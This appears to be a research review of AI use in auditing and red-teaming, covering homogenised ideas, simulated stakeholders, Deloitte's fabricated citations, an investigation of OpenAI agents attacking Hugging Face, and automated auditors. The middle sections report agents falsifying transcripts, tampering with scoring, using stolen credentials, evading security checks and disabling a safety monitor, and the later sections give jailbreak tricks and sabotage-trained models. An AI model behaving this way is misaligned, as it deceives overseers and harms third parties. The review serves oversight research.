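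Asking models for something unusual made their answers more varied, but most still overlapped. When Parikh asked 44 models to name an unusual fruit, they gave 12 different fruits, up from four when asked for just a fruit, but durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers. If ten auditors each ask an assistant for an unusual customer, several of them may get the same one. Of the 25 models that allowed users to turn off extended reasoning, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on, so an auditor who wants variety could try turning it off. Nobody has shown that this works for writing test prompts, which is a very different task from naming a fruit.

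### When people write with a model

Repetitive suggestions from a model can make auditors' findings more alike, although auditors can reject them. In experiments on creative tasks, such suggestions have usually led to more similar ideas. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combines six experiments and finds that people working with AI produced less varied ideas than people working alone (*g* = −0.86, a large effect). *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes the most extreme result, from an experiment on designing toys. Only 6% of the ideas developed with ChatGPT were unlike any other idea in the group, compared with 100% of those developed without it.

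The stage at which the model helps seems to matter a lot. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked 644 people to write metaphors for four experiences, such as sitting through a very boring class, and briefly explain each one. They assigned people to three groups. The first worked alone. The second started with five complete suggestions from GPT-4o, which they could use, change or ignore. The third had to invent their own metaphor before GPT-4o suggested ways to explain it.

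About half of the participants were native English speakers. The others had 34 native languages between them, most commonly Arabic, Portuguese and Italian. Dong and Yakura expected these writers to produce a more varied collection, because languages differ in their stock metaphors. For each metaphor, they measured its similarity to the average of all the others on the same topic in the same condition, so a higher number means less variety:

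| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggested the metaphor | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI suggested only the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Suggested metaphors made both groups' work more alike. This increase in similarity was larger than the original difference between native and non-native speakers, and that difference almost disappeared. Non-native speakers may have lost more variety than native speakers, but this could be due to chance. When people had to come up with the metaphor themselves, their work kept nearly all its variety, and non-native speakers' work remained more varied.

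Non-native speakers with AI help could choose to work in their own language and have the model translate the result. The 84 who did so produced the most varied metaphors of any group, slightly ahead of those who worked in English. They chose the language themselves, so they may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, a multilingual audit team could easily try writing tests in its members' different languages first, which might also uncover failures that English tests miss.

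The result changed when Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the comparison. Texts by writers who had invented their own metaphors now looked at least as similar to one another as texts by those who had received suggestions, because GPT-4o had made everyone's explanations more alike in style. An assistant that only drafts audit reports could likewise make the reports read alike, even if the failures they describe are as varied as before.

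Individual writers had good reason to accept the suggestions. The 351 raters, who didn't know how the metaphors had been written, scored suggested metaphors higher for aptness and quality of explanation in both language groups, and higher for novelty among native speakers. Novelty improved mainly in the weakest metaphors. An audit manager who compares individual results could likewise see the assistant raise nearly everyone's score, and notice the lost variety only after combining the reports.

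Everyone in this experiment received suggestions from the same version of GPT-4o with the same instructions. Varying the instructions might preserve more variety. In an earlier experiment by Doshi and Hauser, AI plot ideas made people's short stories more alike. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeats that experiment with ideas from a model playing a range of characters. Among 97 writers, the stories did not become detectably more similar. The margin of error allows for a small increase in similarity, but not one as large as Doshi and Hauser estimated. The two experiments used different writers, so the characters may not explain the whole difference.

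A company could apply this by giving each auditor's assistant different instructions, such as to focus on chargers for one auditor and supplements for another. The results for metaphors that people invented themselves also support the earlier precaution of writing down some ideas before asking for suggestions.

### Simulated stakeholders

An assessment team can ask a model to speak as someone the system affects, instead of asking it what might go wrong. The shopping company might ask for the reactions of fifty imaginary older customers, which is quicker and cheaper than finding fifty real ones. The result is informative only if the imaginary customers differ from one another roughly as much as real ones do.

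Research so far suggests that telling a model to take on an identity doesn't make it answer as members of that group would. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews studies of models that answer on behalf of social groups. These instructions do change the answers, but the answers often capture only a group's average opinion and miss the variation within the group. Some also resemble what outsiders believe about a group more than what its members say about themselves. This fits the earlier complaint that PersonaTeaming's rewritten prompts sounded like outsiders.

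An impact assessment can miss disagreement it should find if the simulated answers lose the spread of real opinions. Suppose half of the company's older customers want the chatbot to ask about their medicines before it recommends a supplement, and the other half find the question intrusive. A model that reproduces only the average might generate fifty customers who are all mildly in favour. The team would then add the question without learning that it drives some people away.

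Dong and Yakura tested this loss of variety by having GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27b simulate every writer in their experiment. Each model was given the writer's age, sex, ethnicity, education, income, politics and native language, and wrote the same four metaphors. All three simulated groups were less varied than every human group, including the people who had received AI suggestions. The most varied simulated group, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached about 75% of the variety of people working alone.

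The researchers then tried to make the simulations more varied. Having the models write in the imaginary writers' native languages helped, but not enough to match the variety of any human group. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, also helped. However, only GPT-4o mini at the highest setting showed more than a limited improvement, and about one in seven of its words was then gibberish.

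A list of personal characteristics leaves out most of what makes people's metaphors different, such as a class that bored them. Longer descriptions based on interviews might work better, although someone would first have to interview real people. The experiment also used only very short texts, so the gap could be smaller or larger for longer ones, such as a customer's account of a bad purchase.

The value of simulated stakeholders depends on what they replace. Sourati and colleagues note that a model can express a wider range of views than any single person, even if the range is narrower than that of a real group. Simulated customers could therefore add to the objections listed by an auditor who would otherwise consult nobody. If they replace a meeting with twenty real customers, the company will probably hear fewer kinds of objection. The company can't use them in either case to estimate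 how many real customers would object.

### Instructions steer unaided groups too

People who work without AI are also limited in what they explore, because someone has usually told them what to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. Some instructions only told people to make the AI behave badly. Others named a single type of risk and listed its subtypes, gave examples of successful attacks, or defined exactly what counted as harmful.

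Feffer and colleagues then tested how much such differences matter, using models in place of people. They took instructions from five real exercises for human testers and had a model rewrite them for three types of harm, at three levels of detail. The same model followed each version to attack five target systems, for a planned total of 22,500 attacks. A judge model marked the results.

The type of harm named in the instructions affected an attack's odds of success almost as much as the choice of target system did. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined harm and 18.7% when they didn't. The figures for examples and definitions are less reliable because they come from only five sets of original instructions, which also differed in other ways.

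People might respond differently from these models, and success rates don't measure how similar the attacks were. But the exercise shows that the person who writes the instructions partly determines which failures are found. If ten unaided auditors all read the same example of a false medical claim, they may well all look for similar claims. An experiment on homogenisation should therefore give the aided and unaided groups identical instructions. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effect of the instructions for an effect of the assistant.

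## What happened when AI was used in a real audit and a real investigation?

Experiments can measure how often people accept a model's mistakes, but officials and companies act on professional reports, not classroom exercises. Published documents show what generative AI did in two recent reports that relied on it, and how its errors came to light. In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a review that cited nonexistent books. In 2026, three investigators used AI models to read the records of other AI models that had attacked a company.

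### A review with invented sources

Australia uses an automated system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, to penalise jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. In December 2024, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review whether the system was working as intended. The review resembled an AI audit, although the framework is not a chatbot or an image generator.

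Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025. Seven weeks later, a journalist wrote to the department about errors that a welfare academic had noticed. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary there, forwarded the enquiry to Deloitte and wanted an answer the same day. The department later released the correspondence, which begins with that email from Rishniw (2025), in *Urgent response requested*. The journalist's enquiry listed four sources:

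| Source in Deloitte's report | Problem |
|---|---|
| A book by Lisa Burton Crawford on justice in the welfare state, cited on five pages | Crawford confirmed that it does not exist |
| A second book by Crawford, on administrative discretion | Crawford confirmed that it does not exist |
| A 2012 law journal article by Carolyn Adams | It does not appear to exist |
| A 2024 article by Terry Carney | It exists, but under a different title |

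The invented books were plausible because Crawford is a real scholar who had published blog posts with similar titles and a real book on the rule of law. A reader who knew the field slightly would have had no reason to question the footnote, and even an expert might have assumed they had missed the book.

Deloitte cited Carney's article to justify principles for designing the software, such as building it from separate modules. According to the journalist's enquiry, the article actually argues against excessive conditions on welfare. If so, correcting the title would help readers find the article, but the article still wouldn't support Deloitte's point.

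### What the department had agreed to

After assessing the business case, the department had let Deloitte use specific generative AI tools for one purpose, analysing the system's computer code. On 2 September 2025, Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had also used generative AI for two "publishing-related" tasks: summarising a court case, and completing and formatting citations. Deloitte accepted that the tools had probably contributed to the errors.

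In a letter six days later, Rishniw disputed Deloitte's statement that it had informed the employment department of the nature and cause of the errors. According to Rishniw, Deloitte's staff had apologised and described the errors as poorly transcribed citations, but had never told the department that generative AI was the cause. Rishniw also wrote that Deloitte had admitted it did not follow its own policy on telling clients about AI use. Rishniw asked Deloitte to correct its statement to the Department of Finance and to repay the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, because that payment was for a report of professional quality.

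The label "publishing-related" understates the importance of the two extra tasks. Whoever completes a citation decides which work supports a claim, and whoever summarises a judgment decides what readers will think the court held. An error in either task can change the evidence for a conclusion.

The released letters mention no errors in the model's analysis of the code, although this seems the riskier task. That doesn't mean the analysis was good, because hardly anyone outside the department and Deloitte could check it. Outsiders were more likely to catch the citation errors, since anyone with access to a library catalogue can discover that a cited book isn't listed.

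### Did the errors affect the findings?

Deloitte sent updated documents to Rishniw on 26 September. After a review directed by its Chief Risk Officer, it had corrected the citations, revised its summary of the Amato court case, and edited the wording and structure of both documents. Deloitte maintained that none of these changes affected its findings or recommendations.

That could well be true. A finding that came from testing the system or reading its code would stand even if Deloitte deleted every footnote, but a reader would struggle to check it.

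The text around the false citations is the easiest part to check. A reader with both versions could find each sentence that cited a non-existent book, see whether Deloitte changed the sentence, and read the replacement source. The two Crawford books alone give six pages to compare. If Deloitte kept a sentence and the new source supports it, the sentence is probably sound.

Even then, the reader wouldn't know where the claim came from. A consultant may have known the point from experience and asked a model only for the reference. Or the model may have supplied both the claim and the reference, in which case nobody had any evidence for the claim when it went into the report. The corrected page would look the same either way, so the reader would need earlier drafts or a record of what Deloitte had asked the model to do.

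Deloitte also gave the department copies with the changes marked, in an email headed "Not for distribution". Other readers would have to compare the two versions themselves to find the important changes among the edits for grammar and clarity.

Findings based on the code would be even harder to check, because a reader would need the code, Deloitte's instructions to the model, the model's output and some account of how people had tested it. Deloitte added the approved AI use to the report's methodology sections, which suggests that the original version had left out even the use the department had agreed to. Deloitte's letter does not mention adding the two other uses.

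Deloitte's staff first told the department that the errors were limited to poor transcription. That could not explain a reference to a book that doesn't exist, and the court-case summary later turned out to contain errors too. The claim that the findings were unaffected is plausible, but it calls for caution because it depends mostly on assurances from Deloitte, whose first account of the errors was wrong.

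In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), sent on 14 October, chief executive Joanne Gorton accepted that the firm had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes". The apology does not mention AI, which is unhelpful to anyone who wants to know what happened, but its emphasis on review is fair. A model's invented reference reaches the client only if nobody looks it up, and someone could have looked up the four invented references here in a few minutes.

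### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

In the second case, by contrast, the investigators had more evidence than anyone could have checked by hand. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing began communicating without permission, and about 700 of them attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. OpenAI invited three outsiders from AI safety organisations to study how the agents had behaved and why. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

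Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe three visits to OpenAI's offices, totalling six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, estimates that the transcripts alone were as long as 10,000 novels. Three people each reading a novel a day would need about nine years to finish them.

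The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading. They used about $400,000 worth of model time, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided this for free, and the investigators took no other payment. By the last visit, OpenAI was letting them process 400 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute, ten times the original limit.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. Nearly all the others ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI had since blocked access to, so the investigators could not question it.

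Much of the work consisted of searches for a particular kind of behaviour, which Wijk and colleagues call sweeps. A sweep went roughly like this:

1. The investigators chose something to look for, such as attempts to deceive a human.
2. GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript in sections. It listed the entries that seemed relevant, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
3. An analysis agent, also running on GPT-5.6 Sol, read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others. It sometimes had further agents read whole transcripts.
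4. The analysis agent wrote a report on how common the behaviour was, with the most striking examples.
5. The investigators read reports and looked up some of the original passages.

They ran twelve sweeps on the full set of transcripts. Analysis agents also traced messages to the agents that wrote them, worked out when events happened, and sorted messages by project. The investigators chose the questions, interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, and read many messages themselves, along with parts of the transcripts. Analysis agents picked most of those parts, and the others were chosen at random or came from OpenAI's researchers.

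The analysis agents reduced a billion or more tokens to well over a thousand pages. That would still take a person weeks to read, and the three investigators had six days. They had no time to read and use much of the final analysis for three of the twelve sweeps, including one on how agents evaded security checks.

### What the model got wrong

The investigators caught several errors, some only after a while. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. An agent that searched the transcripts for anything interesting made many claims that proved unfounded when checked, although it also found some real conflicts between the agents.

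Some results depended heavily on the definition used, as with the judge models discussed earlier. One sweep found that at least 20% of the agents had expressed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also covered some other ways of cheating. The model that sorted messages by project often confused tampering with transcripts and tampering with the scoring program, so Wijk and colleagues merged the two categories in their charts.

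They tested some of the model's work more directly:

| Task | How they tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the agent that wrote a message | 100 random messages | Found for 99 |
| Estimate when an action happened | 20 actions for which OpenAI supplied the true time | Usually right to within seconds or a few minutes |
| Find transcripts that agents had falsified | Follow-up searches | Found 96, but missed several |
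| Find agents that considered warning a human | Review of the model's 10 examples | 3 to 6 were genuine |

The model did best on tasks with a definite answer. The investigators also hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from the times around it. The median error was 12 seconds, but the worst estimate was off by about nine hours. Most of the known times were close together, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy in stretches of a transcript where the time rarely appeared.

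In a post on X, Greenblatt adds that the analysis agents' output was often overconfident, missing key details or very hard to understand. A single agent could process only a tiny fraction of the evidence at once, so it had to rely on summaries from other agents. If a summary left out an important detail, the agent that combined the summaries could not detect the omission. Greenblatt says the investigators checked the most important claims by hand and asked the agents to present their arguments with evidence, so a person could follow the reasoning.

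Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But they also say that an investigation like this would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

### The check that found the missing evidence

The most useful check was a random sample. During their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack on Hugging Face. To check how complete this collection was, they picked 100 random messages from the agents' message board and tried to trace each to a transcript. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those.

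OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six of the fifteen. It then repeated the search for roughly 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for messages the search had missed, it estimated that the collection held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The first fifteen messages were far too few for a precise estimate, but they were enough to show that most of the evidence was probably missing.

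OpenAI then ran a broader search and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators repeated their check and found the author of 99 out of 100 messages. They concluded that the agents in their collection wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, since one miss in a hundred is compatible with a true figure of about 95%. Some transcripts also had gaps, so the investigators estimated that they had covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity.

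The additional transcripts changed the investigators' account of what had happened. Greenblatt writes that they learned only on the third visit how the agents had organised their work, and that some agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. The investigators reached a decent understanding of much of this on the last day.

The first 285 transcripts covered less than a third of the activity, so reading them more carefully would not have revealed the gap. The sample worked because the investigators could compare the transcripts with the message board, a second record of the same events. An analysis agent did the tracing, so this check also depended on AI. But when the agent finds a message, it can point to the exact place in a transcript for a person to check.

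Falsified transcripts could also mislead even a reader who interpreted them accurately. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent had made the record of a command differ from what the computer had done. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but acknowledge that a good enough forgery might not be detectable from the transcript.

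### Should a suspect read the evidence?

Critics have focused on the choice of GPT-5.6 Sol. Sloan (2026) points out in *Slop-vestigation and the digital pantograph* that a dishonest model asked to search transcripts from related models for misconduct could report finding none.

A model's account could also be misleading without any intent to deceive. One agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's software, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analysis agent's report on this did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it replied that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board". This was the message board on which the attackers coordinated, so the approval had come from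 other attackers.

Wijk and colleagues disclosed this example themselves and saw no specific sign that either agent had understated the deception on purpose. They warn that their impressions of the agents may still be too charitable, because GPT-5.6 Sol chose many of the anecdotes and wrote the summaries. The model may also have made the agents' teamwork look more impressive than it was. Leniency would make the incident seem less serious, while exaggeration could make it seem more serious, so readers can't correct for the bias by shifting every conclusion in one direction.

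The investigators' main defense of using AI is that they had no practical alternative. In a podcast interview with Patel, Cotra says they could not have understood the incident without GPT-5.6 Sol, but also that their method was "completely not robust" to a model that hid the most concerning material. Cotra does not think this happened, and Greenblatt likewise saw no strong reason to expect sabotage. The written report is more guarded, saying that the investigators noticed no lies but are not confident they would have noticed any.

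This reply is a reason to use a model, but not to use this one in particular. A model from another company would have removed the most obvious conflict of interest, though OpenAI might reasonably have refused to send confidential transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, could have worked on OpenAI's own computers. It might have been less capable, but it could have judged a random sample of the same transcripts, and the investigators could have read the cases where the two models disagreed.

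Some findings depend much more than others on GPT-5.6 Sol's honesty. A quotation of an agent discussing how to cheat supports the investigators' claim even if a biased model found it, provided they checked it against the original. But a biased model could have withheld worse examples, and the investigators could not confirm that something was absent by checking a quotation.

The finding that the agents rarely tried to deceive humans is of this second kind. The sweeps found many agents planning to trick automated checks, but only a few weak cases of agents trying to avoid detection by people. This is reassuring, but a model that was lenient or concealing evidence would have produced the same result. OpenAI's researchers told the investigators that their own monitoring had not found anything notable either, although they had not finished. This adds some support, but it comes from the company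 under investigation. The finding that no agent warned a human is less vulnerable to leniency, because a model biased in the agents' favor would have been likely to report such a warning.

Sloan also objects that, even if a model is honest, having it read documents for you only answers the questions you ask, whereas reading them yourself also gives you new ones. The investigation partly supports this. The first sweep for deception missed the falsified transcripts, and the investigators added a sweep for tampering only after stumbling on some examples. But they found those examples while following up the results of an earlier sweep. Delegated reading can therefore lead to new questions if people follow up what it finds, though the investigators had very little time to do so.

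### What readers were told and what they could check

The two reports differ most in how they disclosed their use of AI. Wijk and colleagues disclose it in the main text, under a heading that calls the AI agents "often-unreliable". They name the models, describe the tasks, list errors, and say which results they trust least. Deloitte's readers learned about its AI use only after an outsider had found the mistakes. According to its letter to Rishniw, the disclosure later added to the methodology covered only the use that nobody had complained about.

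If Deloitte had disclosed that a model completed the citations, readers would have known to look them up. A general statement that it had used AI would not have helped much, because readers would have had to doubt everything equally, including parts written entirely by people. The METR and Redwood disclosure is useful because it is specific. For example, the investigators say they prepared one classification of messages at the last minute and never inspected what information the model had received.

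Checking was much easier in Deloitte's case than in the investigation, yet Deloitte seems to have done less of it. If one in ten of a report's references is false, someone who looks up 20 at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one false reference, and would then know to check the rest. Looking up 20 references takes an hour or two. Reading each source to confirm that it supports the sentence citing it takes longer, but that is ordinary work for a firm paid to provide assurance. The three investigators had far more material and far less time, and still found ways to test parts of the AI's work against evidence it had not produced.

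Readers, however, could trace Deloitte's sources more easily than the investigators' evidence. Deloitte's footnotes named books and articles with page numbers, so an academic with no access to the firm could discover that some of these works did not exist. Most of the evidence about the OpenAI agents is in transcripts that the public cannot read. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30. They paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets, so readers can tell them from the agents' own words.

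OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, agreed its seven questions with the investigators, and could remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their substantive claims, but readers have to trust them on this and on what OpenAI removed.

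The report explains its method in enough detail for readers to check it. For example, the breakdown of the 100 traced messages adds up to 101. This error doesn't affect the conclusion, and readers can spot it only because the investigators published the breakdown. People outside the investigation can't check the claim that the agents rarely tried to deceive humans. To do so, another team would need the transcripts, a different model to search them, and enough time to read what that model found.

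## How should the work be divided between people and models?

The three people who investigated OpenAI's agents gave a model most of the reading because they had a billion tokens of evidence and six days to investigate. Most audit teams have more choice about which tasks to automate, which to do with a model's help, and which to reserve for people. The main evidence for letting models do more comes from comparisons in which automated testers found more failures than people did. Companies that build such testers ran the best-known comparisons, so it matters how they measured success in each one.

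### People and programs on the same puzzles

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attacks by 1,674 people on Crucible, a website of hacking puzzles. The researchers all worked for Dreadnode, the security company that runs Crucible and also offers an automated red-teaming platform. In a typical puzzle, the player has to get a chatbot to reveal a secret string of characters. The website can confirm a win automatically, so nobody had to judge whether an answer was harmful.

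Players who used automation on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for players who typed every message. Automation did better on 25 of the 30 puzzles, so the gap is unlikely to come only from the choice of puzzles. On some of them, however, only one or two players who used automation succeeded.

"Automation" here means any program that sends messages, including a simple script that works through a list of variations. Much of its advantage may come from sending more messages. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 messages, compared with 8 for manual sessions. If each message had a 0.5% chance of working, the extra tries alone would raise the success rate from about 4% to about 91%. In one puzzle, a program sent 614 messages to a chatbot protecting a database table called "concessions". The last message misspelled the name as "confessions", and the chatbot printed the secret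 while stating that the request was against the rules.

How the researchers sorted sessions adds to this problem. They labelled sessions with ten or fewer messages as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated, then used a classifier and two language models to sort the less obvious ones. Someone who sent three messages and lost interest therefore counts as a failure of manual red-teaming. People who write scripts are probably also more skilled and more determined than the average visitor.

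Mulla and colleagues recommend that people think up attacks and programs try out the variations, but their own data provide little support for this. Players who used only automated sessions on a puzzle solved it 76.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for those who mixed automated and manual sessions. Manual work may not have caused the lower rate, since players who got stuck working by hand may have turned to a script on the hardest puzzles, but the comparison provides no evidence that it helped.

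People were faster, though. The median manual solution took 1.5 minutes, and the median automated one took 11.6. (The paper calls this 5.2 times faster, but those figures give a ratio of nearly eight.) One player got a secret in only 12 messages by asking the chatbot to write the answer to a riddle without the riddle. The researchers point out that nobody writes a program for a puzzle they can solve in a minute, so nearly all the easy solutions count as manual.

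### Three hours instead of weeks

Two members of the same team went further a year later. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe a Dreadnode agent that an operator tells in ordinary language what to probe. The agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods and 450 ways of altering a prompt, runs the attacks, scores the answers and sorts the results into a report. According to the paper, this cuts red-teaming from weeks to hours.

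The evidence is one test of Llama Scout, a Meta model from 2025. The agent pursued 68 forbidden goals, such as getting the model to write ransomware, and made 7,727 attempts in about three hours without the operator writing any code. Nobody ran the same test with the older tools, so the figure of "weeks" is an estimate. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's, and that a full assessment would take days. Saving even a few days of programming would be valuable to a small team.

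The paper's success rate needs more care. It reports that about 85% of 674 attacks succeeded, but its table of outcomes is less dramatic:

| Outcome | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full success | 401 | 59.5% |
| Partial success | 20 | 3.0% |
| Refusal | 253 | 37.5% |

The 85% figure corresponds to the 573 "findings", of which 421 were full or partial successes. The remaining 152 match the number of findings the agent rated as low severity, so the 85% seems to include 152 attacks that the table of outcomes treats as refusals. A company that wants to know how often attacks on Llama Scout succeeded at least partly would be better served by a figure of about 60%.

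Even that figure depends on a model's judgement, because Moonshot's Kimi K2 both wrote the attacks and scored the answers. A person can correct a score, and the platform then recalculates the totals. The agent removes much of the work of setting up attacks but leaves the operator with more to read. Reading 573 findings at one a minute would take nine and a half hours, about three times as long as the whole automated run.

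### Anthropic's automated auditors

The most impressive results come from Anthropic. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reports that the company compared its automated system with the best human submissions to bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for the flaws they find. The task was to get past classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests, on subjects related to biological weapons. Anthropic combined eight bounty challenges with three generations of its classifiers, making 24 tests. The system did better in 23 and equally well in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty programmes had stayed open for weeks or months.

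The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), gives more detail about the system, which is called Anvil and runs on Claude. In one of the bounty programmes, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a serious way around the classifier for only one of eight test questions, and weaker ones for another three. In a separate test of whether a model would leak information about its reasoning, Anvil found a substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts had needed about 102,200.

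Anthropic built the attacker and the classifiers, and judged how serious the flaws were. It also stood to gain, because the result let it complete a public safety goal about three months before the January 2027 deadline. But generous scoring alone can't explain a margin of 23 to 0 against the best human entries. A company that relied only on people for this kind of task would probably miss serious flaws.

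In those tests, Anvil knew what it was looking for. An audit can also ask what is wrong with a model when nobody has named a suspect behaviour. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) tested three agents on models in which researchers had planted a problem:

- An investigator had to uncover a hidden goal. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, partly because it tended to fixate on its first idea. When the researchers ran many agents and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.
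- A second agent wrote tests for a behaviour that the researchers had specified. In 88% of runs, its test could distinguish a model with the behaviour from one without it.
- A third agent held hundreds of conversations in search of anything worrying and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. A person then had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

Models have improved much since then, so the percentages are probably out of date, but their order may still hold. The agents did best when people had already specified the behaviour.

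*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an automated auditor and a person working together. The team trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless versions. The automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and classified all five correctly.

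The automated auditor's report and average scores pointed to only one of the three. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, including a case in which a model "repaired" a crashing safety monitor by making its detection functions return nothing. But these notes did not stand out in the overall summary, because all five models behaved oddly in many other transcripts. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

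Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the audit needed a human. That is true of the audit they ran, but a program could also pull out the highest-scoring transcripts instead of averaging them, and a newer model might summarise them better. They also note that the automated auditor would have succeeded alone if the harmless models had been as well behaved as the versions Anthropic releases. But the saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did. Rosu and Wang cite a 2026 benchmark on which current auditing systems largely failed against models that researchers had hardened against them, though Bowman might have failed against such models too.

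*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) casts doubt on the common compromise in which people supply the ideas and models do the work. Its evidence comes from a related task, repairing a model's faults rather than finding them. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. However, Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, so the agents never had to decide what counted as a failure.

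### Would better models remove the need for people?

Majumdar and colleagues want people at the centre of red-teaming, which they see as a group exercise in critical thinking. Technical staff look for flaws in the model, policy experts look for conflicts with regulation, and specialists in the field consider what would happen in practice. Majumdar and colleagues accept that programs could take over much of what companies now call red-teaming, so the case for people can't rest on people finding more failures per hour than programs do.

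These people know the setting, which is one reason to involve them. Someone in the shopping company's customer service team may know that older customers often ask the chatbot about supplements but then order by phone, and so never see a warning on the website's checkout page. A model without that information can't test for the problem. This advantage will shrink as models improve and companies give them access to call records and complaints. It won't disappear entirely, because staff never write down some of what they know, but it is a poor basis for a permanent division of labour.

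Legitimacy is harder to automate, because people affected by a decision have a reasonable claim to a say in it. If a company is deciding whether a small risk to its customers is acceptable, a model that perfectly predicts the customers' answer would not give them that say. Keeping a human auditor is not enough either, because an employee who decides alone what risks customers should accept has little more legitimacy than a model that does so. The argument supports involving the people affected, which most audits don't do.

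Somebody has to answer for a false report, however good the model is. The Australian government could ask Deloitte, but not the model, for its money back. Better models would make such disputes rarer without changing who is accountable. However, people can be accountable for work they didn't do themselves, as managers are every day, so the accountable person doesn't have to write the test prompts. That person does have to be named and have enough time and evidence to stand behind the conclusion.

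The last argument is that people come to understand a system by testing it. Workshop participants and students in the studies described earlier worried about losing this understanding, and better models could increase the loss by leaving people less to do. Majumdar and colleagues also want teams to ask what they did, or failed to do, that could cause a failure in real conditions. A team that receives a finished list of 573 findings may fix each one without asking how its own decisions led to a chatbot with so many problems.

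This may be the best reason to keep some hands-on testing, but there is little evidence for it. Developers often learn from faults that someone else discovered, so reading a good report might teach them as much as a day of testing. The shopping company could check this by having two developers test the chatbot for a day while two others read the automated results. All four would then predict the chatbot's answers to twenty new messages. If the readers predict as well as the testers, the company can give up most of the manual work without losing much understanding.

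### Sparing people the harmful material

Automation could also spare auditors some of the psychological harm of red-teaming. Majumdar and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, attribute this harm to offensive or dangerous content and to the adversarial thinking the job requires, and add that both can reduce productivity.

An assistant model helps more with adversarial thinking. If it writes the attacks, the auditor doesn't have to work out how to persuade a chatbot to encourage self-harm. This could be a relief, as invented characters may have been for the PersonaTeaming participants.

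However, exposure to harmful material may get worse, because somebody still has to read the chatbot's answers, and a model that sends thousands of attacks draws far more of them. In a single afternoon, the Llama Scout test yielded detailed self-harm instructions and a comparison of suicide methods, among hundreds of other findings. A person writing attacks by hand would have seen fewer such answers and would have had some idea what was coming. It is reasonable to guess that reviewing a harmful item is easier than inventing one, but this may not hold for a whole day's work.

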